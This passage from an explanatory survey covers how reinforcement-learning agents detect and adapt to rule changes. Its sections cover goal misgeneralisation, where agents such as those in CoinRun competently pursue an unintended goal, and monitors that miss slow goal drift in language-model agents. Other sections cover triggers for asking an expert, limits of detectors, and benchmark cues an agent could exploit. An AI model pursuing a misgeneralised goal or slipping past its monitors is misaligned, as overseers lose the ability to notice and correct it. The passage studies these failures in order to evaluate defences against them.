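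RAPid-Learn receives much more information, including which objects and actions are new. It tries the new actions more often, which is a strong hint when the new action is "select the axe" and the agent can't break a tree. Its published step counts may also leave out the steps to the point of failure, because the algorithm starts counting only after the planner has brought the agent there. A neural agent has to take those steps in every episode, and they count toward its total.

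SPOTTER's experiment has the best controls. Two of its three baselines could use the same hand-written executors as SPOTTER but still needed far more episodes, so the executors alone don't explain SPOTTER's lead. But the baselines lacked the preconditions and effects of each executor, and they kept a separate value for every state, which is a weak form of reinforcement learning by current standards. Sarathy and colleagues didn't test any deep-learning agents.

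The zero scores for pure reinforcement learning on the robot arm are weak evidence about how well it adapts. Lorang and colleagues note that even the unchanged task is hard for such agents, so 500,000 steps may be too few for them to learn anything useful. The other hybrids are better baselines because they also use symbolic knowledge of the task.

The neural baselines haven't learned without human help either. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RAPid-Learn with neural transfer on another crafting grid. To learn the original task at all, the neural agent needed 4 million steps and a reward function that gave it points for intermediate stages. Designing those stages takes much the same understanding of the task as writing a plan. RAPid-Learn would look far better if the comparison included the 4 million steps and worse if it included the hours spent writing its planning model,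 but there is no obvious way to weigh training steps against hours of human work.

Both agents in this comparison used PPO, and the results are averages over ten runs. The last two columns give the number of extra steps each agent needed per episode once it had adapted, compared with the original task. (The paper defines this measure with the opposite sign, but its values only make sense as added steps.)

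| Change | Steps to adapt, RAPid-Learn | Steps to adapt, transfer | Extra steps, RAPid-Learn | Extra steps, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | 68,000 | 114,000 | 117 | 63 |
| Trader must be one cell away | 96,000 | 351,000 | 123 | 89 |
| Fence around the trees | 66,000 | 702,000 | 169 | 91 |
| Crafting table on fire | 252,000 | 127,000 | 143 | 103 |

The hybrid's lead is much smaller here than in the 2022 tests. With the burning crafting table, the neural agent adapted twice as fast, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that the hybrids were faster for every novelty. The neural agent also found the more efficient solution in all four cases. This agrees with Sarathy and colleagues' finding for SPOTTER that a hybrid recovers sooner, but keeping to the old plan can leave it with a longer route than an agent that relearns the whole task.

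Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on what a developer already has. Many robots come with working programs for their standard tasks, so adding the operators and executors takes little extra work. For these robots, the experiments realistically estimate the benefit, at least for changes that break one step and leave the others intact. A developer who starts with only camera images would have to build the planning model first, and none of these papers measures how much work that takes. A more informative experiment would give the neural agent the same ready-made steps and reward it for reaching the planner's intermediate goals. It would also test the hybrids with planning models that contain ordinary human mistakes.

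The choice of changes in these tests also favours the hybrids. RAPid-Learn starts learning only when a step of its plan fails, and almost every change makes a step fail. One exception, in Goel and colleagues' 2024 tests, is a chest that holds all the materials for the pogo stick. The neural agent learned to finish about three steps sooner on average, while RAPid-Learn never opened the chest because its old plan still worked.

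## Failures without an alarm, and alarms without a failure

A novelty detector measures how unfamiliar a situation is, but an operator wants to know whether the agent is about to fail. At the re-keyed door, unfamiliarity and failure occur together, but either can occur without the other. The table gives a documented case for each combination.

| | The agent succeeds | The agent fails |
|---|---|---|
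| Familiar situation | A game agent collects a coin that lies where it always lay in training | A maze agent runs to a corner and ignores cheese that lies elsewhere, although 1% of its training mazes were like this |
| Unfamiliar situation | Zhao's simulated walker still earns a return above 900 after a mild change in friction | The PPO agent at the re-keyed door scores 0.0531 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would raise an alarm in both cases in the bottom row and neither in the top row. It would stop the walker unnecessarily and miss the maze agent's failure. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the detector would already be measuring unfamiliarity correctly.

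### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

The maze agent shows *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward during training, so the reward didn't favour getting the coin.

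The success rate can hide this failure. An agent described in *CoinRun* (2023) trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in its path. The trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Some evidence suggests that agents don't ignore the coin completely, since those of Langosco and colleagues missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

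Whether such an agent has misgeneralised is partly a matter of judgement. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires behaviour that looks goal-directed and earns a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never define "low".

An agent with the wrong goal can still behave consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and scored how strongly the agent preferred each object. In pairings held back from the scoring, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.73% of the time, even though training had done nothing to make these preferences consistent.

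Goals learned early also persisted through further training. Some of the agents trained for one object and then for another, with 3 million steps for each, and still valued features of the first object. Retraining an agent after an alarm could therefore leave part of its old goal in place.

Training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal even when it includes situations that would expose the error. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal does badly on the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal on these levels but performs perfectly on all others loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average return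 is within ε of the best possible, it can end with this one whenever α is at most ε.

For example, let α be 0.01, ε be 0.02, and the loss on each distinguishing level be 0.8. The policy falls short by 0.008 in training, which is within the tolerance ε. If every level after deployment is distinguishing, it falls short by 0.8.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training mazes. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough for CoinRun. Developers therefore can't rely on one safe percentage.

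A better method is to train more often on levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible return minus the agent's own. When the cheese was outside the corner in 1% of levels, every version of this method prevented the failure. It worked less well in a harder task with keys and chests, where one version did worse than ordinary training. That version estimated the best possible return from the highest return seen so far, which is too low when the agent rarely succeeds by chance. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels and some way of producing those levels.

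A readable policy could expose some of these failures before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a decision-tree policy that solved a MiniGrid task with lava. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general goal, and the agent did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Getting stuck is closer to ordinary incompetence than to skilful pursuit of the wrong goal, but the example shows a benefit of making the policy symbolic as well as the world model.

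### Why a model of transitions can miss it

Moving the coin changes the distribution of starting states, p(s₀), but not the transition function, P(s′ | s, a). *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats changes to these as separate types of shift. Because the transition function is the same, an accurate world model remains accurate. When the agent jumps over the coin, the model correctly predicts that the agent will land and the coin will stay where it is, so a detector that counts broken rules would find none.

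A neural world model might react when the coin first appears in an unusual place, but the reaction could be hard to notice because new parts of a level are always hard to predict and the coin covers very few pixels. Once the coin is on the screen, it becomes part of the history the model uses to predict the next image, so it stops being surprising. This is inferred from the design of the KL bound, which Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test on CoinRun.

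Predicted reward is a more promising signal. Dreamer would predict a reward at the right-hand end of the level and not receive it, but by then the agent would already have missed the coin.

Checking results directly has the same drawback but can still limit the damage. Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 95% of levels, and an operator investigates whenever it fails at least two in a group of five. While the agent performs normally, 2.3% of groups would trigger an investigation by chance. If its success rate fell to 59.13%, 68% of groups would trigger one. Someone, or some instrument, must record whether the agent achieved the intended result.

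Monitors for language-model agents have a related weakness. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), every tested monitor that measured surprise step by step failed to detect slow drift in an agent's goal. The monitors did better on abrupt goal changes, so detection seems to depend on the speed of the change.

### Asking an expert for help

An agent that can't recognise its own failure might still avoid it by asking an expert at the right moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. A novice learned with PPO on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and an expert learned on levels with the coin anywhere. The novice then played 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. At each step, a trigger determined whether the expert chose the action instead.

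Five of the triggers measured how unsure the novice was about its action. One prompted a request for help when the probability of the novice's preferred action was unusually low compared with training. All five improved results, even with very few requests. However, most requests came at the far right wall, after the novice had passed the coin. The novice rarely asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level.

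Two other triggers used Deep SVDD, a network trained to place normal observations close to a central point, with distance from that point as the anomaly score. One received the raw image and the other received the novice's internal representation of it. The second did better and triggered requests for help throughout the level, but these requests had no apparent connection with the coin's appearance.

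Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty triggers and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in the level, before the novice has made its mistake. If the novice spends ten steps near the coin and asks with 10% probability at each step, the chance of at least one request there is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A trigger that makes most of its requests at the wall has far fewer left to make near the coin.

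Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers directly on the test levels, which developers normally can't do, to see how much better a trigger could be. Both did much better than all the other triggers, and even better than the expert playing alone.

| Information given to the trigger | Share of steps with a request, coin visible | Share of steps with a request, coin not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
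| Novice's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The trigger that received the raw image learned to activate when the coin appeared. The other activated mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's internal representation doesn't include the coin, because the novice never needed it to earn a reward. That may be too strong, since the information could be present but hard to use. Either way, a detector that relies on the agent's own representation can't be expected to detect what the agent has learned to ignore.

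*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a broader study by several of the same researchers, compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask an expert for help. The 19 test environments included grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. Each method's score was the reward minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, averaged over a range of penalties. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well.

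In the newer study, uncertainty triggers beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the earlier study. The difference probably comes from the type of change. In the newer study, CoinRun became more difficult but the coin didn't move. A novice may well be unsure what to do on a harder level, unlike one that runs confidently towards the wrong place. The published comparison gives overall scores and doesn't separate requests made before a mistake from those made after it.

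Work from 2026 adds little on timing. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a pilot in which the environment changes partway through. The agent had used nearly all its requests for guidance by then and made only 1.0 to 1.6 afterwards. An agent with a limited number of requests therefore needs to save some for late changes.

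Training the trigger looks more promising than setting a threshold on uncertainty. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested both approaches in familiar conditions, on robots controlled by vision-and-language models. A trigger based on uncertainty caught 82% of the moments when the robot needed help, but only 32% of its requests were necessary. A trigger trained on detailed examples caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were necessary. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also made language-model agents better at judging when to ask. But a trigger can learn from such examples to ask about a wrong goal only if somebody has already discovered that the goal is wrong.

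*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that asks for help can learn to perform well even where some mistakes are permanent. Its total regret and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient. For instance, if requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million.

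An earlier result, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), guarantees that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero, not only the average chance per step. This is a much stronger guarantee, because the average can fall towards zero while the total stays high. If the chance per step averages 1 in 100 over 10,000 steps and 1 in 1,000 over a million, a catastrophe is almost certain over either period.

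The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues lets the agent transfer what it has learned between similar states, so it depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If the measure ignored the coin, the agent would treat two screens that differed only in the coin's position as the same state. It could then run right when that was the wrong action, without asking for help.

### Changes the agent never meets

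A change can also go undetected because it lies off the agent's usual path, as when DreamerV2 kept avoiding lava that had become safe. Missing the shortcut slowed the agent somewhat but did no harm.

The consequences could be worse if the change creates a danger. Suppose a warehouse robot always uses one corridor, and somebody builds a ramp too steep for it in another. The robot works normally until a pallet blocks its usual corridor. It then takes the other route and may not detect the ramp until it falls.

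Published detection delays leave out this waiting time. If the robot enters the second corridor in one episode out of 500, the evidence takes 500 episodes on average to appear, however good the detector is. An operator could shorten the wait by scheduling inspections. With 20 rarely used places and one inspection a day, the robot would visit each place at least every 20 days. The inspections would help only if the world model had learned what those places normally look like.

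### A normal view that sets off the alarm

A world model that trains alongside a policy mostly learns the places the policy visits, which can cause false alarms when the agent ends up somewhere ordinary but unfamiliar. Zollicoffer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with FakeGoal, a test on a 6-by-6 MiniGrid level. The agent had always started to the left of a door, with the goal on the right, so it had almost no reason to look back at the door from the far side.

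In the test, the goal was disabled, and only steps involving this fake goal counted as novel. The KL bound, which compares a new image with the model's prediction from the agent's history, often flagged views around the door instead. Its accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-Mare and 0.21 for RIQN. When the agent had trained from both sides of the door, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

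The paper doesn't give the share of novel steps, so readers can't tell what accuracy a trivial detector would get. This makes the improvement more informative than the individual scores. The test covers only one small level, but it shows that the same narrow experience can lead a detector to miss a real change and to mistake a normal view for a change.

Zollicoffer and colleagues consider these alarms technically correct, since the agent hadn't learned about that view. They caution that broader training helps only if it happens to cover the relevant case. This seems too pessimistic for FakeGoal, because starting the agent on both sides of the door requires knowing the original environment but not the future change. Developers can let an agent explore normal but unrewarding places before deployment, although they can't cover everything in a large environment.

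The KL bound's low false positive rate in unchanged environments doesn't rule out this problem, because the trained policy controlled the agent during those tests and mostly kept it in places the world model had learned well. A real change could push the agent into ordinary places it had rarely visited, and alarms there could mislead an operator about the cause.

### Harmless changes

Some alarms correctly report a change that doesn't matter. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine normally has to surface for air, the KL bound almost immediately detected a version with unlimited oxygen, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. It did equally well when the cars in Freeway changed colour. Unlimited oxygen removes a danger, and a car's colour doesn't affect how to cross the road. Earlier experiments with simplified Atari games showed that an agent may still fail after such changes. But Zollicoffer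 and colleagues report no game scores for these tests, so we can't tell how many of the alarms accompanied a failure.

An operator can decide whether to stop by comparing costs. If a share p of alarms comes with a failure, an undetected failure costs L and stopping costs H, then stopping makes sense when

p × L > H

If the agent would fail after 10% of alarms, stopping it at each alarm is worthwhile only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Estimating that percentage requires records of what happened after earlier alarms, including those where the agent coped without help.

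Requiring a second sign of trouble, such as slower progress, would reduce unnecessary stops, so the walker with mildly changed friction could continue. However, it would also delay the response to real failures, and it would not help with an agent that has the wrong goal, which may never set off the first alarm.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

Some of these problems would remain with any detector. Zollicoffer and colleagues cite *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) as evidence that detection may be impossible in certain situations. Two arguments, much simpler than a full theory of learning, show why detection is difficult.

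The first argument concerns overlap between normal and changed environments. Let P be the distribution of observations in the normal environment and Q the distribution after the change. For any alarm rule,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If the change lies off the agent's path, P and Q are identical and TV is zero. The detection rate then can't exceed the false positive rate, so the detector is no better than chance.

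If P and Q differ only partly, more observations help. The sticky lock from earlier fails on 10% of attempts and the worn lock on 50%. For a single attempt, TV is 0.4, and an alarm triggered by a failure catches the worn lock 50% of the time, with 10% false positives. An alarm triggered by at least three failures in ten attempts catches it 95% of the time, with 7% false positives. However, an adversary can aim for changes that a detector cannot distinguish from normal operation.

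The second argument applies even when normal and changed observations never overlap. An agent could have exactly the same training experience in two possible worlds, never seeing the back of a door in either. In one world, the back of the door is a normal view, while in the other it becomes visible only after somebody tampers with the door. A detector trained only on this experience must respond to the view the same way in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them.

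Detection is still possible when something rules out one of the two worlds. The training data may cover all normal situations, which is feasible in a small grid with no randomness. Developers may also know which changes are possible, or that normal states always resemble the recorded ones. A detector can't confirm any of these assumptions about the environment from the training data alone.

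## Testing the whole system on changes its designers have not seen

In most of the experiments described so far, the people who built a defence also chose the changes they tested it on. Such tests can't include a true novelty, because the designers have already foreseen every change in them.

Designers who know the test can fit a system to it without meaning to. For example, someone who plans to change which key opens a door will make sure that the list of named features includes the key's colour, which lets a rule-based system express the change. The group that built WorldCloner also built NovGrid, where they tested it, and the group that built RAPid-Learn also built NovelGym.

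Repeated testing on the same changes also inflates results. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of a detector on the same ten changes, and each setting has a true detection rate of 50%. Any one setting has a 5.5% chance of catching at least eight of the ten by luck. If the settings' results are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 20 does so. By reporting the best setting, the team would then claim a detection rate of 80% or more for a detector that will catch only half of new changes.

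### How SAIL-ON kept the changes secret

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the SAIL-ON programme from 2019 to 2023 partly to deal with this problem. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), some of whom took part, report in *Introduction to open-world AI* that ten teams designed agents and six others evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. Each agent had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one game. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, CartPole and the shooting game ViZDoom, as well as image and activity recognition.

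A typical trial went like this:

1. The agent learned the normal environment in advance. So did a *baseline agent*, a strong agent with no means of handling novelty.
2. Both agents worked through a series of normal instances, such as games of Monopoly.
3. At a moment unknown to the agents, the evaluators introduced a change that lasted for the rest of the trial.
4. The tested agent reported when it detected a change, and kept playing.
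5. The evaluators reset the agent and repeated the trial many times, with the change at different moments.

The baseline agent shows whether a change does any harm. If the baseline plays as well after the change as before it, good results from the tested agent are not evidence that it adapted.

The programme also sorted changes into eight types. The final version of this hierarchy, with the chess examples that Holder and colleagues give, is:

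| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that don't act by themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | What happens when things affect each other | A capture also removes the capturing piece |
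| Environment | Conditions that don't depend on any one thing | Every three turns, all pieces shift forward one square |
| Goals | What other agents aim for | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The re-keyed door would probably count as a change in relations, because a different key now fits the lock. The hierarchy doesn't indicate whether a change helps or harms the agent, or how hard it is to detect.

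### The measures, with ten invented trials

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- *Correctly detected trials* (CDT) is the share of trials in which the agent raises its first alarm after the change.
- *Instances before detection* (FN-CDT) is the average number of changed instances that pass before the alarm. It covers only correctly detected trials.
- *False positives* (FP) is the share of trials with at least one alarm before the change.

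Suppose evaluators run ten trials at the door. Each has some normal episodes followed by 40 with the re-keyed lock.

| Trial | First changed episode | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | Correct, 1 episode passed |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | Correct, 0 passed |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | Correct, 3 passed |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | False positive |
| 5 | 25 | 27 | Correct, 2 passed |
| 6 | 12 | None | Missed |
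| 7 | 30 | 22 | False positive |
| 8 | 16 | 20 | Correct, 4 passed |
| 9 | 22 | 24 | Correct, 2 passed |
| 10 | 14 | None | Missed |

The agent correctly detects the change in 60% of trials, after an average of 2 changed episodes, and has a false positive rate of 20% per trial.

The average of 2 leaves out the missed trials. Counting each of those as 40 episodes would raise the average to 11.5. The false positive rate depends on how long the normal part of a trial lasts. The agent raised two false alarms in 159 normal episodes, or 1.3% per episode. With 100 normal episodes in each trial, the same detector would raise a false alarm in about 72% of trials, if its errors were independent.

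Two further measures describe how well the agent performs its task after the change:

*Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) = tested agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before it

*Performance task improvement* (PTI) = tested agent's performance after the change ÷ (tested agent's + baseline's performance after the change)

Evaluators compute both over all the changed instances and over the first tenth of them. They also compute PTI over the last tenth. With invented success rates for the ten trials, this gives:

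| Episodes | Baseline succeeds | Tested agent succeeds | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90% | 90% | | |
| All 40 after it | 10% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| First 4 after it | 10% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Last 4 after it | 10% | 90% | | 0.90 |

A PTI of 0.5 means the two agents do equally well. When both do badly, PTI can make the tested agent look much better than it is. If the tested agent succeeded in 2% of episodes and the baseline in none, PTI would be 1, the highest possible score, while NRP would be only 0.02.

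NRP has a different problem, because it mixes adaptation with general skill. Suppose the baseline wins 60% of games before a change, and a stronger agent wins 80% before and 60% after. The stronger agent's NRP is 1, although it lost a quarter of its performance and never recovered. Readers therefore also need the tested agent's own results from before the change.

### Results from Monopoly and Angry Birds

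*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent SAIL-ON team's evaluation of the paper's Monopoly agent. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three baseline agents. The evaluators kept their changes to the game secret, even afterwards. The agent won 76% of games when nothing had changed. Each cell below gives the share of trials in which it correctly detected the change, then the share of games it won.

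| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40%, 71% | 47%, 65% | 48%, 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90%, 70% | 90%, 94% | 75%, 62% |
| Properties moved or regrouped | 52%, 75% | 32%, 78% | 32%, 82% |

Detection was only weakly correlated with winning across the nine groups (about 0.17), although nine points are too few to estimate the correlation well. The agent missed about two-thirds of the hard changes to the board's layout but won more games than usual. For hard changes that introduced new classes, the best rival team won 43% of games, even though no rival's detection accuracy was above 24%.

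The agent's design may explain this. The agent chooses each move by estimating the value of the position that would follow, using the current rents, prices and dice probabilities. It reads many of these numbers directly from the game, so a new rent affects its estimates immediately, whether or not it raises an alarm. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that agents trained by reinforcement learning would need retraining even after some simple changes of this kind.

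Results were similar in Angry Birds. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, describes a 2021 competition in which six teams faced six secret changes to the game, including a stronger slingshot and an upside-down screen. Each change had ten trials, and each trial had up to 10 normal games followed by 40 changed ones.

| Team | Correctly detected trials | Changed games needed | Detection score | Game score, millions |
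|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.23 | 24.52 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.13 | 24.58 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.86 | 25.12 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1 | 2.44 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.49 | 26.32 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1 | 1.95 | 19.5 |

This count includes the changed game in which the alarm goes off, so an immediate alarm gives 1 instead of 0. OpenMIND won the detection prize but came fifth in the game itself. BamBirds detected almost nothing but scored nearly as much as HYDRA, which repairs its own planning model. However, BamBirds had won the normal competition in 2019, and the game scores cover only changed games, so they don't separate adaptation from prior skill.

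The detection score is the share of correctly detected trials multiplied by the number of changed games left after detection. A program that ignored the game and raised its alarm at game 11 of every trial would have beaten all six teams. Game 11 always came after the change, so every detection would have been correct. The alarm would have come within 11 changed games, giving a score of at least 100% × (40 − 11), or 29. Nobody could do this because the organisers kept the schedule secret. They also included trials without any change, where such a program would have raised a false alarm every time, but the detection score didn't count those trials.

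### What the programme learned

Holder and colleagues conclude that performance after a change did not directly depend on accurate detection, which fits both sets of results. Some agents that could not adapt still did well because their methods didn't rely on the details that changed. Agents also have limited resources, so detecting changes can leave less for dealing with them.

Alarms can still be useful, because a deployed agent may need one to trigger a halt or restart its learning. SAIL-ON agents usually had to keep playing, and the task scores gave no credit for stopping. The programme's military scenario was an exception. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent earned 1 point for completing its mission, 0.5 for correctly detecting the novelty and aborting, and 0 for failing. Once an agent has detected the novelty, aborting therefore gives the higher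 expected score if its chance of completing the mission is below 50%.

Another, more surprising finding was that the teams' methods for characterising changes did not significantly improve adaptation. This may be because a planner can often act correctly on a wrong explanation, as in the earlier cart example. Holder and colleagues don't give figures for either finding, so it isn't clear how much the results varied between domains.

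They also found no way to measure in advance how difficult a change will be. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that SAIL-ON graded changes as easy, medium or hard to detect and adapt to. Yet the Monopoly agent won more games after layout changes graded hard than after those graded easy. Difficulty depends heavily on the agent, because a change that ruins one method may not affect another.

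Secrecy also makes results harder for outside reviewers to verify, because they aren't allowed to see the changes being tested. SAIL-ON's evidence on reinforcement learning is also limited. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) note in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* that two of the three teams evaluated on their Monopoly simulator didn't use reinforcement learning, and relied instead on methods such as probabilistic reasoning and planning.

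### Four public test environments

OOD-RL-Bench compares detectors in isolation. Four other public environments let researchers change the rules and measure how well an agent copes. One is GNOME, a Monopoly simulator by Kejriwal and Thomas.

| | NovGrid | NovelGym | GNOME | Science Birds Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Puzzles with doors, keys and lava | Making a pogo stick | Monopoly | Angry Birds |
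| What can change | Objects and the effects of actions | Layout, objects, recipes, actions, dynamics and action costs | Dice, colours, prices, board layout and types of object | Physics, objects, the screen image and the goal |
| Ready-made changes | 11 | 12 | Hundreds | 12 |
| Detection measures | None | None | Whether and when the agent reports a change | Correctly detected trials, changed games needed |
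| Adaptation measures | Reward at once, after one episode and after convergence; steps to converge | Drop in success, steps to adapt, final success, steps per episode | Share of games won, overall and near the end | Total score in changed games |
| Secret changes in official tests | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each environment lacks something needed to test a reinforcement-learning agent that has a novelty alarm. NovGrid is the simplest and works with any MiniGrid level, but Balloch and colleagues left detection measures to future work. Researchers using it would have to record the alarms themselves and add runs in which nothing changes. They should also write new changes or, better, have another team write them, because every designer can study the ready-made ones.

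GNOME comes closest to a full test of the system. In one of its changes to Monopoly, the expensive property Boardwalk gets a colour of its own, so its owner can build there without also buying Park Place. A good agent should exploit this. Other changes, such as a biased die, are visible only in the statistics. Evaluators can also sample a new number of dice for each game, so learning one new value isn't enough.

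An agent's inputs can reveal a change before anything unusual happens. When Goel and colleagues add an object in NovelGym, the neural agent's lists of observations and actions grow longer. A program could detect the change by counting the entries, without learning anything about the world. Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that GNOME's evaluations depend on teams acting in good faith and not using such cues. NovGrid avoids the most obvious cue by fixing the number of actions and the size of the observations.

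### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Schema's language models played, tests adaptation differently, because agents must work out each game's goal as well as its rules. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to make each game new. They rejected games that resembled existing video games and compared their own games in pairs. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

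Like SAIL-ON, the benchmark depends on keeping some tasks secret. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 private ones for competitions. The foundation believes AI models had already learned the format of its earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3, for example, the model used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt didn't mention that code. The foundation therefore argues that secret tasks must be of a different kind from the public ones. Schema's 99.2% comes from the public games because, as Zeng and colleagues note, the other sets aren't available for general academic use.

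In March 2026, the best frontier model scored only 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them in September, using the standard *harness*, the program that connects a model to the games. This harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model keep only the notes it writes down.

Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large gain from the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory can therefore affect the score as much as the choice of model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%,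 which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between their scores on the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%.

How a game is presented also affects its difficulty. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of five text games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games. The text versions weren't exact copies, but the result suggests that part of the difficulty of the original games is turning a picture into useful symbols.

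With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The PPO agent's slow recovery at the re-keyed door is therefore a weakness of that kind of agent, and no longer of AI systems in general. Astra's approach also resembles the symbolic methods in this field. Astra wrote down objects, rules and plans in a compact notation. When ARC Prize let it run code, for one game it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

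Results from these games carry over only partly to other environments. The games have no randomness, and they wait for the player's next move, so a model has unlimited time to think, while a robot that is losing its balance must react quickly. The run that scored 62.7% also cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test alarms. Every game is new from the start, so there is no normal period in which an alarm would be false. The agent never has to notice that a rule it relied on has stopped working. An agent that treated everything as unfamiliar could get a perfect score, but in a warehouse it would waste time re-exploring the same corridors. Researchers could adapt the benchmark by letting an agent master a game, secretly changing one rule in half of the later runs, and counting the alarms in each half.

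### A checklist for judging a claimed defence

- **Who chose the changes?** The strongest evidence comes from changes chosen by a separate team and kept secret until the designers had fixed the system and its alarm threshold.
- **Did the test include runs without a change?** There must be enough of them. If a detector raises no false alarm in 300 normal episodes, its true rate is probably below 1% per episode. After 30 clean episodes, it could still be almost 10%.
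- **What do the rates and delays count?** Look for false alarms per episode, and a delay that starts when the change first becomes observable. Missed changes should appear beside the average delay.
- **Could the agent detect the change from a side effect of the test?** Examples are a longer list of actions, a new label in the data or a change that always comes at the same time.
- **Does the alarm improve the outcome?** Compare the system with the same agent without its alarm, and with one that never stops learning.
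- **How well did the agent perform before the change?** Without its own earlier score, skill can look like adaptation.
- **Which kinds of change are missing?** A broad test includes sensory and dynamics changes, sudden and gradual ones, harmless ones, new shortcuts, and a case where the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.
- **What did people supply?** Count the named features, hand-written rules and hints about new objects, and check whether the rival agents had them too.
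- **What did recovery cost?** The report should give real steps, computing time and any damage or crashes along the way, as well as the final score.
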